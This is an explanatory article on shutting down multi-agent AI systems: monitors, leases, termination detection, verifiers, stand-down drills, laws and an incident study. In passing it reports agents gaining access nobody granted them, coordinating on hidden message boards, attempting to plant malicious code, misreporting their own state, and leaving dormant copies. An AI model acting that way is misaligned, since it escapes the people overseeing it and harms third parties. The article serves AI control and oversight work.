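A monitor that checks the system every minute and is wrong once in 1,000 checks raises about 526 false alarms a year. If the firm has two real incidents a year and the monitor detects both, only about 0.4 per cent of alerts are genuine. At that rate, a full automatic shutdown would do more harm than good. But if briefly pausing the queue costs only £5, an automatic pause is worthwhile when more than about 0.17 per cent of alerts are genuine. The monitor could therefore pause the queue on its own and leave the decision on a full shutdown to a person.

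Even the full automatic shutdown passes the test if the danger is great enough. For example, if the agents might sign a £20,000 contract every minute, waiting half an hour could cost £600,000.

The calculation leaves out how people react to repeated interruptions. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish report, relays a warning from the security company Check Point that users may try to bypass controls that interrupt their work too readily. Check Point considers an automatic stop necessary when an attacker has taken over an agent, because people can't react fast enough. For the more common case of an agent that pursues its task too single-mindedly, it recommends blocking the unsafe action and offering a safe alternative. In its own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without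 any security control. Check Point sells security products, and its results may not carry over from research experiments to a working system.

The NCSC gives similar advice on automating cyber defence, where a wrong action can also disrupt a business. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC has outlined a way to estimate the risk of each defensive action, so that defenders can automate the least risky ones first. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, adds that more research is needed on how to prove that an apparently low-risk action is in fact low-risk.

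Automatic stops also do nothing about incidents that the monitor misses. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. It missed the same 20 attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. A firm might reduce false alarms by requiring two monitors to agree. If each independently raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, they would agree on one about once every two years. But if each independently detects half of all real incidents, they would agree on only a quarter of them.

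### Does dependable shutdown conflict with fault tolerance?

Cloud engineers want work to continue when the orchestrator, the software that manages it, fails. Leases conflict with this goal if the orchestrator issues them, because a part stops when it loses contact with the issuer of its lease. Any crash of the orchestrator would then shut down the whole system.

A separate lease issuer removes much of the conflict. If the orchestrator crashes, the issuer continues to renew the other parts' leases, so they keep running. If the manager orders a shutdown, the issuer stops renewing them and those parts stop. Restart rules can work the same way. Before restarting, a crashed program checks with the stop controller and stays off if a shutdown is in force. Otherwise, it recovers within seconds.

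The issuer can still fail. A single issuer that is unavailable 1 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. With three copies, any two of which can together renew a lease, downtime falls to about 2.6 hours a year if the copies fail independently. A faulty update installed on all three would remove that advantage.

A part that can't reach any issuer can't distinguish a network failure from a deliberate cutoff. Designers have to choose in advance what it should do, and the choice can differ between functions. The purchasing firm could have its agents stop buying when they lose contact, because a late order usually costs little, but let the check for recalled parts continue. It could also require leases only for actions that affect the outside world, so that its servers and internal network keep running through a fault. Even then, the agents will occasionally stop buying when nothing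 is wrong with them.

### Are excessive permissions the real problem?

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who formerly directed work on machine learning ethics at X, argues that calls for an off switch after the Hugging Face attack distract from a deeper flaw, according to Zee News. She says companies give agents more tools and credentials than their work requires, though she still calls for effective shutdown capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that an earlier NCSC document similarly warns of excessively broad access. That document summarises a report the NCSC wrote with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US.

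The strength of the objection depends on how long a problem goes unnoticed. If a system does harm at a rate of *h* per minute, and staff need *D* minutes to detect the problem and *T* minutes to stop the system, the total harm is

*h* × (*D* + *T*).

Narrower permissions reduce *h*, which lowers the harm both before and after detection, whereas a faster shutdown reduces only *T*. The table applies this to the purchasing system, where *h* is £100 a minute.

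| Design | Harm if detection takes 60 minutes | Harm if detection takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown takes 30 minutes | £9,000 | £3,500 |
| Shutdown takes 1.5 minutes | £6,150 | £650 |
| Shutdown takes 30 minutes, agents can spend half as fast | £4,500 | £1,750 |

Halving what the agents can spend helps more than a much faster shutdown when detection is slow, but less when detection is fast. In July, agents were active on the internet for days before OpenAI connected them with the attack, which supports Chowdhury's emphasis in that case. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly said in an NCSC statement that relying on detection alone after an incident would not be enough.

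Narrower permissions also simplify a shutdown, because the stop controller has fewer credentials to revoke and fewer outside services to contact. But they can't replace a shutdown. A purchasing agent needs permission to buy, and the fault in the example is that it buys too much. A spending limit would slow the losses, but it would have to be high enough for the busiest legitimate day, so a faulty agent could overspend on any quieter day. The agents in the July incident also gained access that OpenAI had never given them, so a review of their assigned permissions would not have shown everything they could reach.

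## How can anyone check that everything has stopped, and what do laws require?

To confirm a shutdown, someone has to check every part of the system, the messages travelling between the parts, and anything that could restart the work. Even if every part is idle, a message still in transit can set one working again. Some copies and effects are also beyond the operator's reach. Few laws require a way to stop a running AI system, and those that do give little detail about how much of the system it must cover.

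### Why idle parts do not prove that the work has ended

Suppose staff check two purchasing subagents one after the other. At 14:05:00 they find the first idle. At 14:05:05 the second sends the first a message and then goes idle, so staff find the second idle when they check it at 14:05:10. Both observations were correct, but the first subagent is working again because of the message.

Checking both at the same instant isn't enough, because the message could be in transit. The work has ended only if every part is idle and no message is in transit at the same moment. Computer scientists call this condition termination.

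A confirmation on a screen is weak evidence that everything has stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, which proves only that one component received it, and a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

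### Detecting termination with three agents

In 1980 the Dutch computer scientists Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method for detecting termination when one agent starts the work and the rest join in as messages reach them. Each agent counts the messages it has sent that the recipients have not yet acknowledged. The method has three rules:

1. When a message brings an agent into the work, the agent holds back its acknowledgement of that message. It acknowledges any later messages immediately.
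2. Once the agent is idle and its own count is zero, it sends the acknowledgement it held back and leaves the work. A new message can bring it in again.
3. When the agent that started the work is idle and its count is zero, all the work has ended.

The table follows an orchestrator, a buying agent and a pricing agent. The numbers are each agent's count after the step.

| Step | Orchestrator | Buying agent | Pricing agent |
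|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The orchestrator sends the buying agent a task and goes idle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The buying agent asks the pricing agent for a price and goes idle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. The pricing agent sends a price and goes idle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. The price arrives, and the buying agent acknowledges it and resumes work | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. The pricing agent acknowledges the request from step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
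| 6. The buying agent finishes and acknowledges its task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After step 3 all three agents are idle, so someone checking their activity would wrongly conclude that the work was over. The orchestrator's count is still 1, which shows that it isn't. The count can't reach zero too early because every agent still involved has yet to send an acknowledgement to the agent that brought it in, and these pending acknowledgements form a chain back to the orchestrator. This guarantee requires one acknowledgement for every message.

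The method fails if part of the system is unknown. Suppose the buying agent starts a program through an outside service and nothing counts that request. The buying agent can then finish and send its acknowledgement, and the orchestrator's count falls to zero while the program is still running. The same happens if an agent misreports, for example by acknowledging its task before finishing it. The count also misses messages sent outside the official channels, as it would have missed those on the improvised message boards that OpenAI's agents used in July.

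If the pricing agent crashes after step 2, the buying agent waits forever for an acknowledgement, and nobody learns whether the work has ended. An emergency shutdown can cause the same problem, especially if it kills the orchestrator, whose count is used to decide whether all work has ended. For a shutdown, it would be safer for the stop controller to keep the counts, using records from the harness and the queue.

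Termination also doesn't rule out a restart. At 23:00 the purchasing system might have no active parts and no messages in transit, yet the nightly job would start it again three hours later. Designers can account for the job by treating it as a message the system has sent itself for delivery at 02:00. The count then stays above zero until someone cancels the job.

### The independent verifier

A faulty agent can misreport its own state, so evidence that it has stopped has to come from another source. In Lu's proposed procedure, a separate verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access after the shutdown. Neither the agents nor the shutdown software can change the verifier's criteria or records. Without this restriction on the shutdown software, it would check its own work against the same list of parts it used for the shutdown, even if that list was faulty.

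The verifier can be less capable than the agents, because checking a specific safety condition can be easier than doing the agent's task. Lu calls this solve-verify asymmetry. A simple program can check whether a process is running without understanding why the agent started it. Lu notes that the asymmetry doesn't hold for every safety property. For instance, a saved instruction that would restart the work may look like any other note in a shared folder.

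A verifier of the purchasing system could test the shutdown from the outside as well as read the firm's records. It could present a revoked credential to a supplier's service and check that the service refuses it. It could also ask suppliers which orders they had received since 14:00 and compare those with the firm's books. An order that only the suppliers had recorded would reveal a part of the system that the firm didn't know about. The supplier that hosts the fourth subagent would have to report on its own platform, and the verifier should record that report as an unchecked claim.

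Lu proposes that the verifier record what it checked, the evidence and any unresolved findings, and that people decide whether testing can safely resume. A report that said only "shutdown complete" would not distinguish parts the verifier found stopped from parts it never looked for.

### Stand-down drills

A verifier can check a real shutdown, but it is better to find out before an emergency if the stop doesn't work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations run a "stand-down drill" before they give agents access to any system. The organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The proposal is aimed particularly at national security and critical infrastructure, where buyers could require the drill as a condition for using agents.

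A more detailed version comes from Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece for companies that run broadband networks. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a notice to a supplier that is waiting to go out and an account update in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether:

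- the queued actions stopped
- the agent's credentials no longer work
- the tasks it had passed to other agents were cancelled
- the logs recorded what happened.

The drill's timing is its most useful feature, because an agent stopped halfway through its work leaves behind messages in transit and delegated tasks, while one that has finished is easy to stop. Tsipursky also suggests bringing in an outside evaluator to confirm that access has really ended, even when a service provider reports that all is well.

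A drill also needs a deadline, because without one a queue that happened to empty after half an hour could pass. Eurasia Review proposes that people must be able to halt an AI system's unauthorised actions "within the time the mission requires". With 60-second leases, the purchasing firm can expect every part that checks them to stop within 91 seconds, so a part still acting after two minutes has failed the test.

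If staff tell the agent to stand down and cut off its access at the same time, a successful stop doesn't show which action worked. To test whether the controls work without the agent's obedience, the firm could run a second drill in which a simple test program replaces the model and ignores every instruction to stop. If the program can still place a simulated order after the deadline, the controls depend on obedience.

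Homeland Security Newswire says agents must be tested as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they can do together, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. When an agent is tested alone, no other agent can take over its duties after it is stopped or send a message that restarts it.

### How often to test the stop

An emergency stop can break without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. Safety engineers face the same problem with equipment such as emergency valves. They estimate the average probability that a protective function will fail when someone needs it as

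*P* ≈ *λ* × *T* / 2,

where *λ* is the rate of failures that stay hidden until the next test and *T* is the time between tests. The 2 is there because a failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

If hidden failures occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, or one every ten years, a shutdown system tested yearly has a 5 per cent chance (0.1 × 1 / 2) of failing when needed. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. The formula is an approximation that works when the failure rate *λ* multiplied by the time between tests *T* is small. The exact figure for yearly tests is 4.8 per cent.

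These figures assume that each test would reveal any fault. Suppose the monthly drill finds only 80 per cent of faults, perhaps because it never includes the supplier's platform, and a full test once a year finds the rest. The probability of failure is then

(0.8 × 0.1 × 1/12 / 2) + (0.2 × 0.1 × 1 / 2) ≈ 1.3 per cent.

That is about three times the figure for complete monthly tests, and most of it comes from faults the monthly drill misses. Adding the supplier to the monthly drill would therefore help more than running the existing drill every week.

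The failure rate is harder to establish than the test interval. If a firm tests its stop every month for five years and finds no faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 faults a year, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, even with monthly tests, the stop would have a 2.5 per cent chance of failing in an emergency, six times the chance at a rate of one fault every ten years.

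The formula fits software poorly because software doesn't wear out at a steady rate. A stop that worked this morning will usually still work tonight if nothing has changed, but a single update can disable it. Suppose the purchasing firm updates its system every week, and each update has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the stop. The stop would then fail about 0.52 times a year, and with monthly tests there would be a 2.2 per cent chance that it is broken when the manager needs it. Testing each update before it goes live would catch these faults immediately. Lu similarly requires a new check whenever the relevant configuration changes.

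If the firm tests the shutdown only after its own updates, it can miss changes made by others. A model provider can alter a model without changing its name, and a supplier can change how its platform handles revoked credentials. Regular drills help find those changes.

The formula also treats the emergency and the failure of the stop as unrelated. In an AI system, one fault may cause both. For example, an agent that gains administrator access might also damage the stop controller. A drill with a well-behaved agent provides little evidence of whether the stop would work in that case.

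### Activity beyond the operator's reach

Some activity remains even after a perfect drill and a prompt stop. This happened to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, during a cyber evaluation for which it had deliberately enabled internet access. Eurasia Review reports that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But one agent had already tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Ending the run could not have withdrawn that submission, which a human maintainer of the project refused.

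Perez proposes that the law require a delay before certain actions become final, so that they can still be cancelled or undone. For example, a bank transfer would wait before it settles, a deleted file would stay recoverable, or a message would wait for release. If the purchasing firm's orders became binding only after an hour, a manager who stopped the system at 14:00 could also withdraw the 120 orders it had sent since 13:00. Perez would limit the rule to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where the delay would be dangerous.

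Copies of a model are a separate problem because each can run without the others. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* warns businesses not to confuse stopping their own AI service with stopping every copy of a model elsewhere. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. Even a search that finds each copy with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, will miss at least one of 20 copies about 64 per cent of the time.

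Regulators have faced this problem when ordering companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A 2024 court order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid imposed a similar requirement. Perez points out that both orders rely on the company's own sworn statement that it has complied. An outsider can't easily confirm that a model is gone, since anyone with access can copy the weights quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

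*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the most serious cases into those where people could regain control at extreme cost and those where they could not regain it at all. The distinction comes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers only potential catastrophes, so a purchasing system that buys too much would not qualify.

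When control is extremely costly to regain, Gruetzemacher calls for a response in two stages. Containment deprives the AI system of what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. Threat neutralisation then removes the danger before anyone lifts those measures. A contained system may survive for a while, and if people restore the networks while it is still a threat, they will face the same emergency again. Neutralisation can be simple after an accident, when breaking the link agents use to coordinate may be enough. It is much harder with a system that works against people, because it may have left dormant copies on many devices.

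No response plan can help when control is impossible to regain, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Gruetzemacher argues that better security could make regaining control possible, though extremely costly, in some of these cases. Examples of such security are energy plants that people can shut down by hand, and autonomous machines whose hardware accepts only commands with a valid cryptographic signature. He presents these as physical or mathematical barriers that even a very capable AI system could not get around by persuasion or reasoning. How far that is true depends on the details, since a person with the signing key could still be deceived into using it.

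The distinction is more useful for planning than during an incident. An operator who missed one dormant copy could wrongly believe that control had returned. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that detection and verification are crucial but leaves them outside the framework. Yet the second stage depends on them, because people need to know that the threat is gone before they switch the networks back on.

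### What laws require a stop to reach

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop in only seven. Some of those seven concern a service or a customer's licence, and only the laws of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping an AI system while it is running.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The supplier must build in this ability, and the organisation that uses the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The purchasing system would probably not count as high-risk, because buying supplies is not among the listed uses.

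Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, gives both dates.

No public authority can use the stop button. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but the company may have up to fifteen working days to comply, which is too slow for an emergency. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind on which many systems run. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

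California came close to a broader requirement in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and to state in advance when they would do so. A full shutdown would have covered the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The requirement would also have applied to companies operating large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

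Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 lost its shutdown requirement before it became law. As introduced, the bill would have required organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return control to people. The version that passed requires them to have a risk management policy instead.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, would apply to developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue. According to Perez, they would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular patterns of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined kind of incident. The bill is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Developers would also have to preserve the model's weights and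 the records of its activity, which would help investigators but also allow the model to be restarted.

The table compares what these texts cover.

| Text | What the stop must reach | Copies | Subagents | Disruption from the stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | System must halt in a "safe state", which the Act doesn't define | Law, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
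| SB 1047 | Training, the model and its derivatives | Those the developer controls | Only if they run on a covered model | Developer must consider critical infrastructure | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Montana's 2025 law | No stop required | None | None | No stop required | Law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Model output, access, patterns of use, a whole system | Only within the developer's control | Only through the model or access they use | Secretary must consider critical infrastructure | Introduced on 23 July 2026, referred to a House subcommittee |

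The entries on subagents follow from where each stop acts. A stop on a developer's model, for instance, affects only the subagents that use that model. Article 14 might cover more if a court treated the orchestrator, its subagents and the queue as a single "system", or less if the subagents belonged to a supplier.

None of these texts adequately covers copies of a model that other people hold. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop its own service, but it can't stop a copy on a stranger's computer. SB 1047 covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, which avoided demanding the impossible but left those copies out. The UK government used a similar argument against giving itself a shutdown power. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, it rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones on the grounds that blocking models in Britain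 would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

Perez found that neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies the order in which to carry out its shutdown measures, and that no law in force provides for stopping a system at several points at once. A firm could therefore comply fully and still trigger a backup program by stopping an agent too early.

IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* describes the Senate's AI Emergency Button Act as a proposal for an "emergency button" that would make AI systems easier to shut down. ITPro reports that an attempt to pass it by a fast-track procedure failed on 16 September 2026. Eight days later Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House. Another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the national standards institute, NIST, develop standards for controlling AI agents. Its sponsor,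 Josh Gottheimer, complains that nobody can currently see the agents on a network or verify who built them. If he is right, standards that made agents identifiable would help someone checking a shutdown more than another emergency button would.

South Korea and Vietnam already give officials some of the power that the American bills propose. Under a 2020 provision, the head of any central government agency in South Korea can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company can refuse only for good cause. Perez doubts that this would work, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated body exists to use it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system. Officials can also order a suspension.

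A legal duty to have a shutdown mechanism isn't evidence that the mechanism works. In September 2026 Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, issued an executive order asking experts to recommend safeguards, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks of whether they work. Gulf News notes that the order doesn't establish that a reliable, universal shutdown mechanism exists. The order also creates no duty for developers until California acts on the recommendations.

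Connecticut is preparing a trial that could provide some inspectors for these checks. From 2027 to 2030, the state may approve up to five independent organisations to assess whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Perez cautions that taking part is voluntary and that the organisations can't compel anyone else to give them access. Without access to the supplier's platform, an inspector, like the purchasing firm, couldn't see what was still running there.

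### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez also studied incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He found that nobody and nothing stopped the system in 972 of 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent. In 340 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, about half of all the incidents, a stop would have been possible but didn't exist. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

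Perez started with 1,480 incidents recorded up to May 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his method. He had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 from the same reports, each without access to the other's answers. For each incident, they classified whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. He settled disagreements between the models himself or by rules he had registered in advance.

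Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

Companies sometimes decide to shut down a system themselves, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts. Automatic stops, the kind closest to what people imagine as a kill switch, were the rarest.

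Perez examined what was missing in the 632 incidents without a usable stop. In 506, the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to compel their use. In the other 126, the technology would first have had to be built. The balance was reversed for agents, systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, where the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 incidents.

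Perez's study includes 120 incidents with agents, of which 38 ended in a stop and 35 had no usable stop. That leaves 47 in which people had a usable stop and didn't use it. Unused stops were more common than missing ones in these incidents, which suggests that clear rules on when to stop agents may matter as much as better controls. The numbers are small, though, and the two AI models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

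The 80 per cent figure describes incidents in the database, not AI systems in general. The database collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a system that someone stopped before it did harm. The figure is also higher because Perez didn't count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete. An incident that was over in seconds, such as a car crash, therefore usually counts as one without a stop.

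The classification is also less certain than it looks from the totals. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. They disagreed mainly about cases where an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to. A reader might call a stop feasible in such a case, or might say that nobody had the authority to require it. The models split in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

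Perez's finding that legal authority was usually missing depends partly on a rule he set beforehand. He classed harm from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as fake images of real people, as a legal gap because there was no duty to remove the content. He concedes that a reader who cares more about the difficulty of screening such content could class many of those cases as technical gaps.

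The study offers little evidence about systems like the purchasing firm's. Of the 30 agent incidents in which the technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. In the whole set, Perez identified just two cases in which a system resisted being stopped or corrected, one with a robotaxi and one with a chatbot. His data end two months before the attack on Hugging Face.
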